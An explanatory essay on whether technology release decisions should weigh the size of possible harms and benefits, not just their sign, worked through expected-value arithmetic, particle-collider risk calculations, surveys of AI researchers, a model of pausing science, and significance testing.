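# Whether the size of expected effects, not only their sign, should decide if a technology is released

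## Release decisions, and the difference between the sign and the size of an effect

A release decision is a choice about whether to make a technology, a product, a model or a piece of knowledge available to people whom the releaser does not fully control. A drug company makes one when it starts selling a new medicine, as does a programmer who posts source code publicly. A program that runs only on its maker's own computers has not yet been released. After a release, other people decide how the technology is used, and the releaser often cannot take it back, so she has to judge its effects beforehand.

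Someone deciding whether to release a technology can ask whether the release will probably do good, or how much good and harm it could do and how likely each is. The two questions usually lead to the same choice, but they can't be relied on to do so when an unlikely harm is much larger than the likely benefit, as people have feared with particle colliders, some biological research and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

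### The terms

An effect is a difference from the baseline, which is what would happen without the release. If 60 of 100 patients recover on a new drug and 50 would have recovered without it, the drug's effect is 10 more recoveries. The sign of an effect is whether it is good (positive) or bad (negative) compared with the baseline. Its size is how far it is from the baseline in either direction. A two-minute delay and a two-hour delay are both negative effects, but the second is much larger.

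Before a technology is released, nobody knows which effect it will have, only a range of possible outcomes. The expected value of the release is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Risky business*, a study of gambling in rhesus monkeys, gives the example of an option that pays $2 half the time and nothing the other half. Its expected value is ($2 × 0.5) + ($0 × 0.5) = $1, the same as a certain dollar. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, since no single play of that gamble pays $1.

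The median is the middle outcome, with half of the probability on either side of it. It can be far from the expected value. A raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $100 has a median payout of $0 and an expected payout of $10. A tail risk is a small probability of an outcome far worse than the typical one. Fire is a tail risk for a homeowner because it is very unlikely in any given year but could destroy her house.

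Values need a unit, and money is often a poor one. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and it may rise more slowly than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, retells an example that Bernoulli gave in 1738. A lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot, although its expected value is 10,000 ducats for both of them. The same sum of money matters more to a man who has little. Decision theorists therefore put utilities in place of money and call the result expected utility:

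EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is an act such as a release, o ranges over its possible outcomes, P is the probability of each outcome if someone performs the act, and U is the outcome's utility. Many theorists read P as a degree of belief, which suits new technologies because nobody can release the same one many times and count how often disaster follows.

### Two rules that can disagree

Under the sign-only rule, a developer releases a technology if its effect is more likely to be good than bad, regardless of how good or bad. Under the expected-value rule, she releases it if the probability-weighted sum of benefits and harms is positive. Three invented gambles, measured in units of utility with the baseline at zero, show when the two rules lead to different decisions.

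| Likely outcome (95%) | Unlikely outcome (5%) | Median | Expected value | Sign-only rule | Expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | -300 | +10 | 9.5 - 15 = -5.5 | release | hold back |
| +10 | -100 | +10 | 9.5 - 5 = +4.5 | release | release |
| -1 | +100 | -1 | -0.95 + 5 = +4.05 | hold back | release |

Both of the gambles with a likely gain of 10 are "probably good". They have the same chance of a benefit and the same median outcome. They differ only in the size of an unlikely harm, but that difference is enough to make the average outcome positive for one and negative for the other.

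The gamble with a likely loss of 1 is the opposite case. It resembles a technology that costs a little to release and has a 19 in 20 chance of being useless, but a 1 in 20 chance of being enormously useful. This technology is worth releasing even though it will probably be useless. A developer who follows the sign-only rule will therefore release some technologies that do harm on average and hold back others that do good on average, so the rule is not simply the more permissive of the two.

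The expected-value rule and the sign-only rule both check whether a sum is above or below zero, but they add up different numbers. The expected-value rule multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The sign-only rule does the same after replacing the value of every good outcome with +1 and of every bad one with -1. Under the sign-only rule, the gamble with the harm of -300 and the gamble with the harm of -100 both come to 0.95 - 0.05 = +0.90. The dispute is about whether benefits and harms may be treated as equal in size. Where they really are of similar size, as in many everyday choices, treating them as equal changes nothing.

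Even a complete ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, which contains more information than their signs, may not settle a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. One walker assigns utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 for her and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Another walker assigns the same outcomes 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 for him and leaving it has (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, so he leaves it at home. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, but they differ in how bad they find getting wet relative to the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Doubling all of one walker's utilities, or adding 7 to each, would not change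 that walker's choice, because the choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally among means to an end, but it has serious critics. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, lists the main challenges as infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

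The opposite shortcut is to consider the size of a harm and ignore its probability. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, criticises this in the popular version of the precautionary principle, which assumes the worst about a new substance until someone proves otherwise. He imagines two pesticides with one preliminary study each, in which pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer and pesticide B shows no signs of doing so. A regulator who assumes the worst must put as much effort into controlling B as A. Tomasik would rather assign rough probabilities, say 0.9 and 0.4, which he accepts are somewhat arbitrary, because assuming a probability of 1.0 for both is even more arbitrary. He argues that the expected-value calculation still supports a high degree of caution with fundamentally new technologies, because the possible harms are so large and lasting.

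### Where the sign-only rule turns up in argument

Few people would defend the sign-only rule in those words. It tends to arrive inside some other claim.

One argument for releasing a new technology is that most technologies turned out well, so the next one probably will too. This is reasonable evidence about probability, but the argument is incomplete because counting successes leaves out the size of the failures, and ninety-nine modest successes may not outweigh one disaster. The blog Astral Codex Ten offers a stronger version, that science and technology have been great bets because their benefits were much greater than their harms. This version already considers the size of effects as well as their sign. Anyone who relies on it still has to show that the new technology resembles the old ones in the size of its worst outcome as well as its usual one.

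In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum page of *the technology bucket error*, one participant supposes a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 90% chance of abundance. He concedes that a person could accept those odds and still file AI under "technology is generally good", but he thinks the stakes and the difficulty of changing course override that heuristic. The other agrees that the risk is far too high and supports careful regulation. He objects only to treating AI as an exception to the rule, because it may turn out very well in the most probable scenario. The two hardly differ on the facts, but the second is describing the most likely outcome while the first is weighing all the possible outcomes and their stakes.

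The claim that most experts expect a benefit also leaves out the size of the effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% of probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Across all respondents, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

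So an accurate headline about what most researchers expect would leave out both tails. We can't calculate the expected effect from the survey either, because respondents gave probabilities but no magnitudes. A 5% chance of something extremely bad is consistent with both the gamble with a harm of -100 and the one with a harm of -300. Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers are not expert forecasters, and that their predictions are one piece of evidence rather than a reliable guide.

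The same pattern appears in newer figures. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, covers a further round of the survey, answered in December 2024. Researchers were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies. The article also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, but their results are compatible, because a person can expect AI to have a positive effect and still see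 a 10% chance of disaster.

A third claim, that a lot of something is harmless if a little of it is, can fail when a disaster would also destroy the benefits accumulated so far. Someone might argue, for example, that biology teachers haven't caused a catastrophe, so a machine that teaches biology to everybody is safe. Suppose that each use of a technology adds a benefit of 1 and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 500 and wipes out all gains so far. The expected value is about +0.5 for one use and +43 for a hundred. At 5,000 uses, a disaster is more than 99% likely and the expected value is about -463. If gains and losses merely added up, the expected value of many uses would have the same sign as that of one. Anyone arguing from small-scale experience has to establish which case applies.

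Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the related mistake of reasoning that a technology will be fine because its future is completely uncertain. It criticises the economist Tyler Cowen's argument about AI. Complete uncertainty would not justify even a belief about the sign of the effect, let alone its size.

### Why signs are attractive

Computing an expected value takes work, and people often skip it. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, an experiment on how people choose between lotteries, compares actual choices with strategies including the "Most-Likely" heuristic. A person who uses this heuristic picks the lottery with the higher chance of winning and disregards the size of the prizes, much as the sign-only rule disregards the size of effects. According to *Testing process predictions of models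 of risky choice*, Enlightenment scholars thought mathematical expectation captured rational choice, but its simplest versions soon proved poor descriptions of what people do. This doesn't settle what people ought to do, which is the question in a release decision.

Signs are easier to know than sizes, which is a better reason than convenience for deciding by sign. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) separates forecasts of whether an event will happen from the benefit or harm that follows if it does. He argues that payoffs are prone to model error, which comes from assuming the wrong probability distribution, while yes-or-no forecasts are not particularly prone to it. The difference is largest for heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare extreme outcomes account for much of the average, and can be marginal for the bell curve.

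When losses are heavy-tailed, the average loss can be much larger than the median loss. In a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed one, a number called the tail index determines how quickly large outcomes become rare. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses an index of 1.15 for an illustration. With that index and a smallest possible loss of 1, the median loss is 1.83 and the average is 7.67. Lowering the index to 1.10 raises the median by about 3%, to 1.88, and the average by more than 40%, to 11. A small error in the index can therefore cause a large error in the average loss while barely changing the median.

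Taleb still thinks the size of an effect matters as well as its sign. He writes that people are paid in dollars or in survival, not in probability, and so "payoff swamps probability" when tails are heavy. He adds that, counterintuitively, making the tails heavier can lower the chance of an outcome more than one standard deviation from the average while raising what such outcomes contribute to that average. A technology could therefore cause fewer bad events than another and still do more damage on average.

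The difficulty of estimating sizes is a real problem for the expected-value rule. In the gambles above, harms of -100 and -300 differ only by a factor of three, and an error of that size reverses the decision. But a developer who ignores sizes is in effect estimating them all as equal, which is usually worse than an honest guess. How accurate the guess must be depends on the case. If the unlikely harm were estimated at -30,000 but was actually a tenth as large, the average would still be 9.5 - 150 = -140.5, and the decision would not change. Precision matters when the chance of harm is near the break-even probability, where expected benefit and expected harm cancel.

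## How the sizes of benefit and harm determine the sign

### The break-even probability

A releaser can work out the break-even probability from the sizes of the benefit and the harm alone. Suppose that a release brings a gain B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, compared with the baseline, and let p be the probability that it goes badly. The expected value of the release is then

(1 - p) × B - p × L

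This is zero when B = p × (B + L), so the break-even probability is

p* = B / (B + L)

The release does good on average if the chance of the bad outcome is below p*, and harm if it is above.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| same as the gain | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 times the gain | 9.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 times the gain | 0.99% | 1 in 101 |
| 10,000 times the gain | 0.01% | 1 in 10,001 |
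| 1,000,000 times the gain | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,001 |

When the loss L is much larger than the gain B, the acceptable risk p* is approximately B/L, so a loss ten times as large reduces the acceptable risk to about a tenth. Under the expected-value rule, a developer who is 99.99% sure that nothing will go wrong should release if the loss is a thousand times the gain, but not if it is a million times the gain.

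The sign-only rule applies the 50% threshold in the table's top row to every decision, but that threshold is right only when the gain and loss are the same size. In the earlier gambles with a likely gain of 10, the break-even probability of harm is 10/310, or 3.2%, when the harm is 300, and 10/110, or 9.1%, when the harm is 100. The chance of harm was 5% in both, which is low enough only for the gamble with the smaller harm.

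Real releases have more than two possible outcomes. The formula still holds if B is the average of the good outcomes and L the average of the bad ones, weighted by their probabilities. L can therefore be far from the harm of a typical accident. If 99 accidents in 100 would do as much harm as a successful release does good, and the hundredth would do 10,000 times as much, the average harm is about 101 times the benefit. The break-even probability of an accident is then about 1%, rather than the 50% it would be if every accident were typical. Asteroid impacts have this kind of distribution. In most years they kill nobody, but Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, estimates an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts.

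By the same formula, anyone who names a maximum acceptable risk implies a ratio of loss to gain. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) retells a story in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have called off the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as the bomb igniting the atmosphere, had been greater than three in a million. If he meant this literally, he thought the loss would be about 330,000 times as large as the gain from having the bomb. He also said that the calculated risk was slightly below his limit. This is hard to believe, because the wartime analysis contained no probability, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to Kent that Compton had invented the number.

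### A collider priced in dollars

Running a particle collider poses the same problem as releasing a technology, even though the machine stays in its tunnel, because a disaster would reach people who have no control over the experiment. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory started up in 2000. It smashes heavy atomic nuclei together, and some people feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could fuse with nearby nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists thought this close to impossible, and no strangelet has appeared.

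Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, worked out whether RHIC was worth the risk in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recasts his calculation as an equation and then solves it again with other numbers:

net benefit = research benefit - cost of building and running - (probability of catastrophe × loss)

| Input | Posner | Johnson's alternative |
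|---|---|---|
| Research benefit per year | $250 million | $350 million |
| Research benefit over ten years, discounted | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running, discounted | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of catastrophe over ten years | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Value of one life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Loss from human extinction, discounted | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
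| Expected loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net benefit | -$100 million | +$1.1 billion |

"Discounted" means that future sums count for less than the same sums today, which is why two prices for human extinction are in circulation. Posner multiplied $50,000 by 6 billion people to get $300 trillion, then doubled the result as a rough allowance for future lives. Mises Daily quotes the resulting $600 trillion from his book and ridicules it. Discounting over the ten years of operation lowers this figure to the $500 trillion in the calculation, much as it lowers the research benefit from $2.5 billion to $2.1 billion. Using $600 trillion would make the net benefit -$200 million, so the choice of price doesn't affect the sign.

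Johnson's alternative calculation has a small inconsistency. He says he scaled up $35,000 in the same way as Posner, but $180 trillion is about the total without doubling for future lives. With the doubling, the loss is about $350 trillion and the net benefit is about $950 million, which is still clearly positive.

Either of Johnson's two changes alone would flip the sign. Raising only the research benefit gives +$800 million. Lowering only the value of a life, while keeping the allowance for future lives, gives about +$50 million. The sign would also flip if the research benefit were only 5% higher, if the costs were 6% lower, or if either the probability or the loss were 20% lower. Posner admitted that he "plucked" the benefit of $250 million a year "out of the air", and nobody can know such a number to within 5%. But he also called it a gross exaggeration, meant to give RHIC the benefit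 of the doubt, so in his view the true result was worse than -$100 million.

The costs to count also depend on when someone does the calculation. Once the machine was built, the construction money was spent whether or not it ran, so a decision about switching it on should have counted only the cost of running it. A risk that made the whole project not worthwhile could then have looked acceptable.

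The value assigned to a life matters more than any of this. Studies of how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs put it at around $5 million. Posner used a hundredth of that, because he thought people's willingness to pay for safety falls faster than the risk itself and may reach zero for tiny risks. His figure implies that a person would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for five cents, instead of the usual five dollars. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand, and that ignoring tiny risks is a known error that cost-benefit analysis should correct. At $5 million each, 6 billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion. Even without discounting or counting future lives, the expected loss is then $30 billion, which no plausible research benefit would outweigh.

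Johnson then considers extreme values for the loss. If he counts every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, at $129,000 a year, the loss comes to nearly $4 septillion (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). If the loss is infinite, the calculation breaks down, because a probability of zero gives an expected loss of zero, while a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite one. A physicist's assurance that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could mean either probability. The loss could also be valued at zero, because American tort law generally awards no damages for death itself, and a quick end of the world might involve no other harm that it compensates.

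He concludes that cost-benefit analysis sheds little light on such a case. That is fair for Posner's result, which is too close to zero for its sign to mean anything. But the exercise shows that the answer depends mostly on the probability and the value of a life, and less on the benefits of physics. Parson, reviewing Posner's book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, was persuaded that catastrophic risks deserve more attention, but thought that Posner had developed his framework thinly and applied it unevenly.

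Many physicists rejected the calculation for a different reason. When The Harvard Crimson asked experimental physicists at Harvard whether Posner's calculations were on target, they unanimously said no. One of them, Gary Feldman, said that risk-benefit analysis is useful only if the risk isn't zero. This is consistent with the formula, since any finite loss multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. But when the loss is $500 trillion, even a tiny probability can make the expected loss larger than the net benefit. In Posner's figures, RHIC's benefits exceed its costs by $400 million, so the break-even probability is 1 in 1.25 million over ten years.

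### Multiplying a risk bound by the loss

Before RHIC started, two groups of physicists, one led by Busza and the other by Dar, tried to put an upper bound on the risk of a strangelet disaster. They based their bounds on the fact that cosmic rays have hit the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without turning them into strange matter. Dar's group put the risk at less than 2 in 100 million over the ten years of the experiment, and called this bound "safe and stringent". Busza's group published several bounds, depending on how pessimistic its assumptions were.

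Kent objects that nobody can tell whether such a number is small without multiplying it by the number of people who would die. With 6 billion people alive, a probability of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. The table gives expected deaths for the revised bounds from Busza's group. Its last column gives the result of Posner's calculation with each bound in place of his probability.

| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound | Net benefit with Posner's other inputs |
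|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 billion (Busza, least cautious) | 0.12 | +$400 million |
| 2 in 100 million (Dar, main bound) | 120 | +$390 million |
| 2 in a million (Busza, intermediate) | 12,000 | -$600 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (Busza, most cautious) | 60,000 | -$4.6 billion |

The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper bound on the risk, and Kent doesn't claim that RHIC would kill that many people on average. He stresses that the evidence was also consistent with a risk of exactly zero. He asks only whether the bound would be reassuring on its own if the physicists' theoretical arguments turned out to be wrong. To answer this, he thinks one should imagine that the risk is as high as the bound allows, and then decide whether to go ahead.

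Kent thinks it clear that the government would never have approved RHIC if everyone knew it would kill exactly 120 members of the public, and he guesses that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. He then argues that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. This assumes that a gamble is no better than its average outcome and that many deaths at once are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Multiplying the bound on the probability by the world's population is the ordinary way to calculate an expected value. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd", but someone who rejects it needs another way to compare a small chance of a vast loss with a large chance of a small one.

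Kent and Posner disagree about whether the risk is acceptable at the bound from Dar's group. Kent finds it unacceptable, while Posner calculates an expected loss of only $10 million, so RHIC easily passes. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on a life. If each of the 120 expected deaths cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $600 million and RHIC would fail by $200 million.

The early safety papers contain plain errors about size. The first version of the Busza group's paper said a risk bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", although that bound would have allowed 600,000 expected deaths. The group removed such comments after Kent criticised them, but by his account the laboratory did not seek new authorisation based on the revised paper or publicise the change.

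Kent derives a stricter standard from nuclear waste policy. The British radiation authority would not accept a risk above one in a million per year from an event that might kill about five people. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same gives a limit of about 1 in a quadrillion (10^-15) per year for an event that would kill everyone. Kent then includes future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives a hundred years, there will be 10^17 lives, ten million times the present population. Counting them lowers the limit by the same factor, to 10^-22 per year.

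These limits don't account for the experiment's possible benefits, and Kent accepts that this criticism is partly fair. It doesn't affect his test, because people who would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people already know that it has benefits. It does affect the limit of 10^-15. New physics might lead to a discovery that saves or enables a great many future lives, and the chance of this, though small, needn't be small compared with 10^-15. It might equally lead to some other unforeseen harm. So a very unlikely benefit can in principle offset a very unlikely catastrophe, but only for those who think that scientific progress does good on balance. Kent adds that even a successful argument of this kind would show only that the benefits justified the risk, whereas Brookhaven had claimed that the risk was negligible.

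Kent has little sympathy for the view that an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk, which is roughly 1 in a billion per year from large asteroids. He argues that an industry killing 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

### Benefits that grow with the stakes

Kent's step from 10^-15 to 10^-22 assumes that future people would lose everything in a disaster and gain nothing from the experiment. Practical Ethics' *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, a post on an Oxford blog about CERN's Large Hadron Collider, makes the opposite assumption. Suppose that the collider has a probability p of destroying humanity and otherwise makes every life X times as good. With N lives at stake, running it is worthwhile if

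(1 - p) × N × X > N

N appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves X > 1/(1 - p). If the risk is one in a billion, the collider has to improve the average life by only about one part in a billion, which is like adding two and a half seconds to a life of eighty years. The inequality is the same break-even formula as before, with a loss of everything, N, and a gain of N × (X - 1). A larger N raises both in proportion, so p* doesn't change.

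The calculation holds only if the benefit reaches everyone who will ever live. One reader objected in the comments that benefits may fade over time, like ripples in a pond. If only the next few generations gain and all later ones stand to lose, a longer future raises the loss without raising the gain, and Kent's stricter limit applies. The author replied that fundamental knowledge may not fade, since Pythagoras' theorem is still as useful as ever. Another reader pointed out that the choice might be between running the collider now and running it after more study, in which case people in the far future would lose very little by waiting.

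Two people who accept the expected-value rule and agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about the sign of the expected value if they disagree about how long the benefits last compared with the losses.

### Pausing science for a year

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applies this reasoning to science as a whole. Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also enable small groups to engineer deadly viruses sooner. He calls the period after they gain this ability the "time of perils".

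He begins with a thought experiment about whether a parent should pause science for one year. She knows that the time of perils will start when her child is born, and that from then on everyone will have an additional annual probability d of dying in a biological catastrophe. She can't prevent this danger, but the pause would delay it by a year.

If science continues, the child spends one more year in danger. With probability d the child dies and loses a lifetime of utility, U. The grandchild is then never born, which costs another U. The expected cost of the year of science is therefore 2dU. The benefits take so long to arrive that only the grandchild enjoys them. Write x for the proportional improvement in the grandchild's life from higher income and y for the improvement from better health, and the benefit is about (x + y)U. The two are equal when

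d* = (x + y) / 2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25%. In his model, utility rises with the logarithm of income and a healthy year is worth 2 units, so the improvement in life from higher income, x, is about 0.0025/2, or 0.125%. To estimate y, the proportional gain in lifespan, he starts from a world life expectancy of 72.8 years, which had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. He attributes 56% of that rise, or about 0.19 years, to science, which makes y about 0.26%. The break-even danger is half the sum of x and y, or roughly 0.2% a year. Given how uncertain x and y are, he would accept a break-even value anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%.

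Caring about more distant descendants raises the threshold. If great-grandchildren count too, the harm is 3dU and the benefit is 2(x + y)U, so d* rises from 0.19% to 0.26%. It rises because each additional generation benefits as much as the one before, while only the child bears the risk without benefiting. As in the collider case, this increase depends on the benefits lasting.

The fuller model adds up the utility of everyone from now on, once with science as usual and once with a one-year pause. It is less favourable to science in one respect, because the dangers arrive before the benefits. Clancy assumes that the time of perils starts in about 15 years and that an engineered virus would spread around the world quickly. An average scientific discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the typical person. He also assumes a 2% chance each year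 that the world changes so much, perhaps through advanced AI, that past trends stop being a guide, which reduces the weight of distant benefits. Even so, the break-even danger hardly changes, at 0.1545% a year in the simpler version and 0.1315% in a version with more realistic health assumptions. The higher figure is equivalent to a catastrophe killing half of humanity once every 320 years, or to one and a half times the 2021 death toll of covid-19 every year.

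To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which biosecurity experts debated with superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting short-term events. The table gives the risks he infers from their answers.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Break-even value of that chance | 0.13% to 0.15% | 0.13% to 0.15% |
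| Yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | about 19,000 to 91,000 years | about 95 to 470 years |

The first two rows favour science by a wide margin. The experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even danger, and the superforecasters' is less than a sixtieth. The two estimates differ by a factor of 18, but the sign is the same for both.

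Extinction does make a difference, because it also destroys whatever would have come after the period the model covers. Clancy measures the value of this future in years of the present world's total utility. In his more realistic version, a year of science is worth a week or two of that utility after subtracting ordinary pandemic deaths, or about eight days with the experts' forecasts. The expected loss from extinction in one more year of peril is the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future. Dividing eight days by the experts' yearly extinction risk of 0.0229% gives about 95 years, so the year of science does harm on average if the future is worth more than that. The superforecasters' lower extinction risk raises this threshold to about 19,000 years. Many people expect humanity to prosper for more than another century, so they would have to favour a pause if they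 trusted the experts, but probably not if they trusted the superforecasters.

Clancy concludes that science should be accelerated, not paused, and that philanthropists should reduce its dangers through separate projects. He thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would sacrifice the benefits without delaying the danger. If it is not too late, he sees an even chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% and by 50% gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

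Clancy is more than 90% confident that faster science is good, but this is a belief about the sign, and he acknowledges that a large enough loss in the remaining 6% of cases could outweigh everything else. He declines to do that calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. It may also be hard because his guesses imply another 6% chance that the danger is high and faster science shortens it. A more valuable future therefore increases both the possible loss in the first case and the possible gain in the second, and the expected value depends on which effect is bigger, which he doesn't estimate.

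### How the number of uses can flip the sign

The earlier example with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per use did good on average at a hundred uses and harm at 5,000. A riskier example makes it easier to see where expansion should stop. Suppose that each use brings a benefit of 2 with 99% probability, and otherwise causes a catastrophe of -100 that also cancels all the benefits so far and ends any further use. The chance of getting through K uses without a catastrophe is 0.99^K, so the expected value of K uses is

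0.99^K × 2K - (1 - 0.99^K) × 100 = (2K + 100) × 0.99^K - 100

| Number of uses | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +0.98 |
| 10 | 10% | +8.5 |
| 50 | 39% | +21.0 |
| 100 | 63% | +9.8 |
| 124 | 71% | +0.1 |
| 125 | 72% | -0.4 |
| 200 | 87% | -33.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | -99.9 |

The expected value peaks at about 50 uses and turns negative at 125. Each use offers a gain of 2, but the possible loss is 100 plus the benefits already built up. After 49 uses these benefits come to 98, so the possible loss is 198 and the break-even probability is 2/(2 + 198), or exactly 1%. Each use after the 50th does harm on average. Going from 50 uses to 100 lowers the expected value by about 11, but 100 uses are still better than none, so a releaser who checks only whether the total is positive will expand too far.

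Accepting that textbooks and teachers explain biology to the present number of learners doesn't commit a person to accepting an AI model that explains it to everyone. If one learner in 10,000 would cause a pandemic, a thousand learners would create a 10% chance of one, and a hundred thousand would make it almost certain. The real rate must be far lower, because millions of people have studied biology without causing one, but that record can't show that a much larger number of learners would be safe.

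The kind of people who learn might change, as well as their number. A difficult degree selects for patience and talent, and it puts students among teachers and classmates who may notice if one of them seems dangerous. Someone who learns alone from a machine isn't screened in either way. But this screening isn't reliable. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, recruited from top universities.

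The textbook argument is still useful as evidence. If a release would barely increase the number of people who can do harm, it would barely increase the risk. Relying on this argument requires estimating how many more people would gain the dangerous ability, and how the benefits and harms grow with that number.

The net effect can also change from negative to positive as a technology spreads. Suppose that a telephone costs 10 and that every pair of people who can call each other gains 1. Five telephones cost 50 and connect ten pairs, for a net loss of 40. Fifty telephones cost 500 and connect 1,225 pairs, for a net gain of 725. A small trial would make the network look like a waste of money. Similarly, information about a flaw in widely used software can do harm while only a few attackers have it, but may do good once everyone who maintains the software knows what to repair.

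## Medicines and software: testing for the sign or for the size

Drug regulators and software companies make thousands of release decisions, so they have standard rules for making them and records of the results. Both usually use a significance test, a way to judge whether an observed effect could easily be due to luck. This test is closer to the sign-only rule than to the expected-value rule. Economists have calculated what would change in each field if the size of effects counted too.

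### How a significance test works

Suppose that a company is testing a drug for high blood pressure. It randomly assigns n patients to take the drug and another n to take a placebo, and starts from the null hypothesis, which is that the drug has no effect. After the trial it takes the difference between the two groups' average results and divides it by the standard error, the typical difference that luck alone would produce:

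Z = observed difference / (σ × √(2/n))

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients' results vary. The company then compares Z with a critical value, usually 1.96. If the drug has no effect, Z will exceed 1.96 in 2.5% of trials. This percentage is the test's significance level, the chance that a useless drug passes. It is different from the chance that a drug that passed is useless.

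Three invented trials, with σ at 10 units of blood pressure, show what the test leaves out.

| Patients per group | Observed fall in blood pressure | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 3.0 | pass |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | pass |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 | fail |

The drug that lowers blood pressure by 0.3 units passes, while the one that lowers it by 1.5 fails, although the best estimate of its effect is five times as large. A big enough trial can make almost any real effect significant. Researchers do consider size when they plan a trial, because they choose n so that the test's power, its chance of detecting an effect they care about, is usually 80% or more. But once the results are in, whether the drug passes depends only on Z.

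If nobody knew anything about the effect beforehand, a Z of 1.96 would mean the drug had about a 97.5% chance of doing some good. The test therefore resembles a sign-only rule with a stricter threshold than 50%, and the threshold stays the same however much the drug could help or hurt.

### The complaint about size, and a reply

The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak think that their colleagues often check whether an effect is statistically significant but not whether it is large enough to matter. *The Standard Error of Regressions* (McCloskey and Ziliak 1996) scored 182 papers from the *American Economic Review* of the 1980s on 19 points of statistical practice. One point was whether a paper avoided "sign econometrics", their name for discussing the sign of an effect without its size. *Size Matters* (Ziliak and McCloskey 2004) reports that 70% of the 1980s papers did not distinguish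 statistical from economic significance, and that practice got worse in the 1990s. McCloskey also argues that a test is no use to science without a loss function, which states how bad each kind of error would be.

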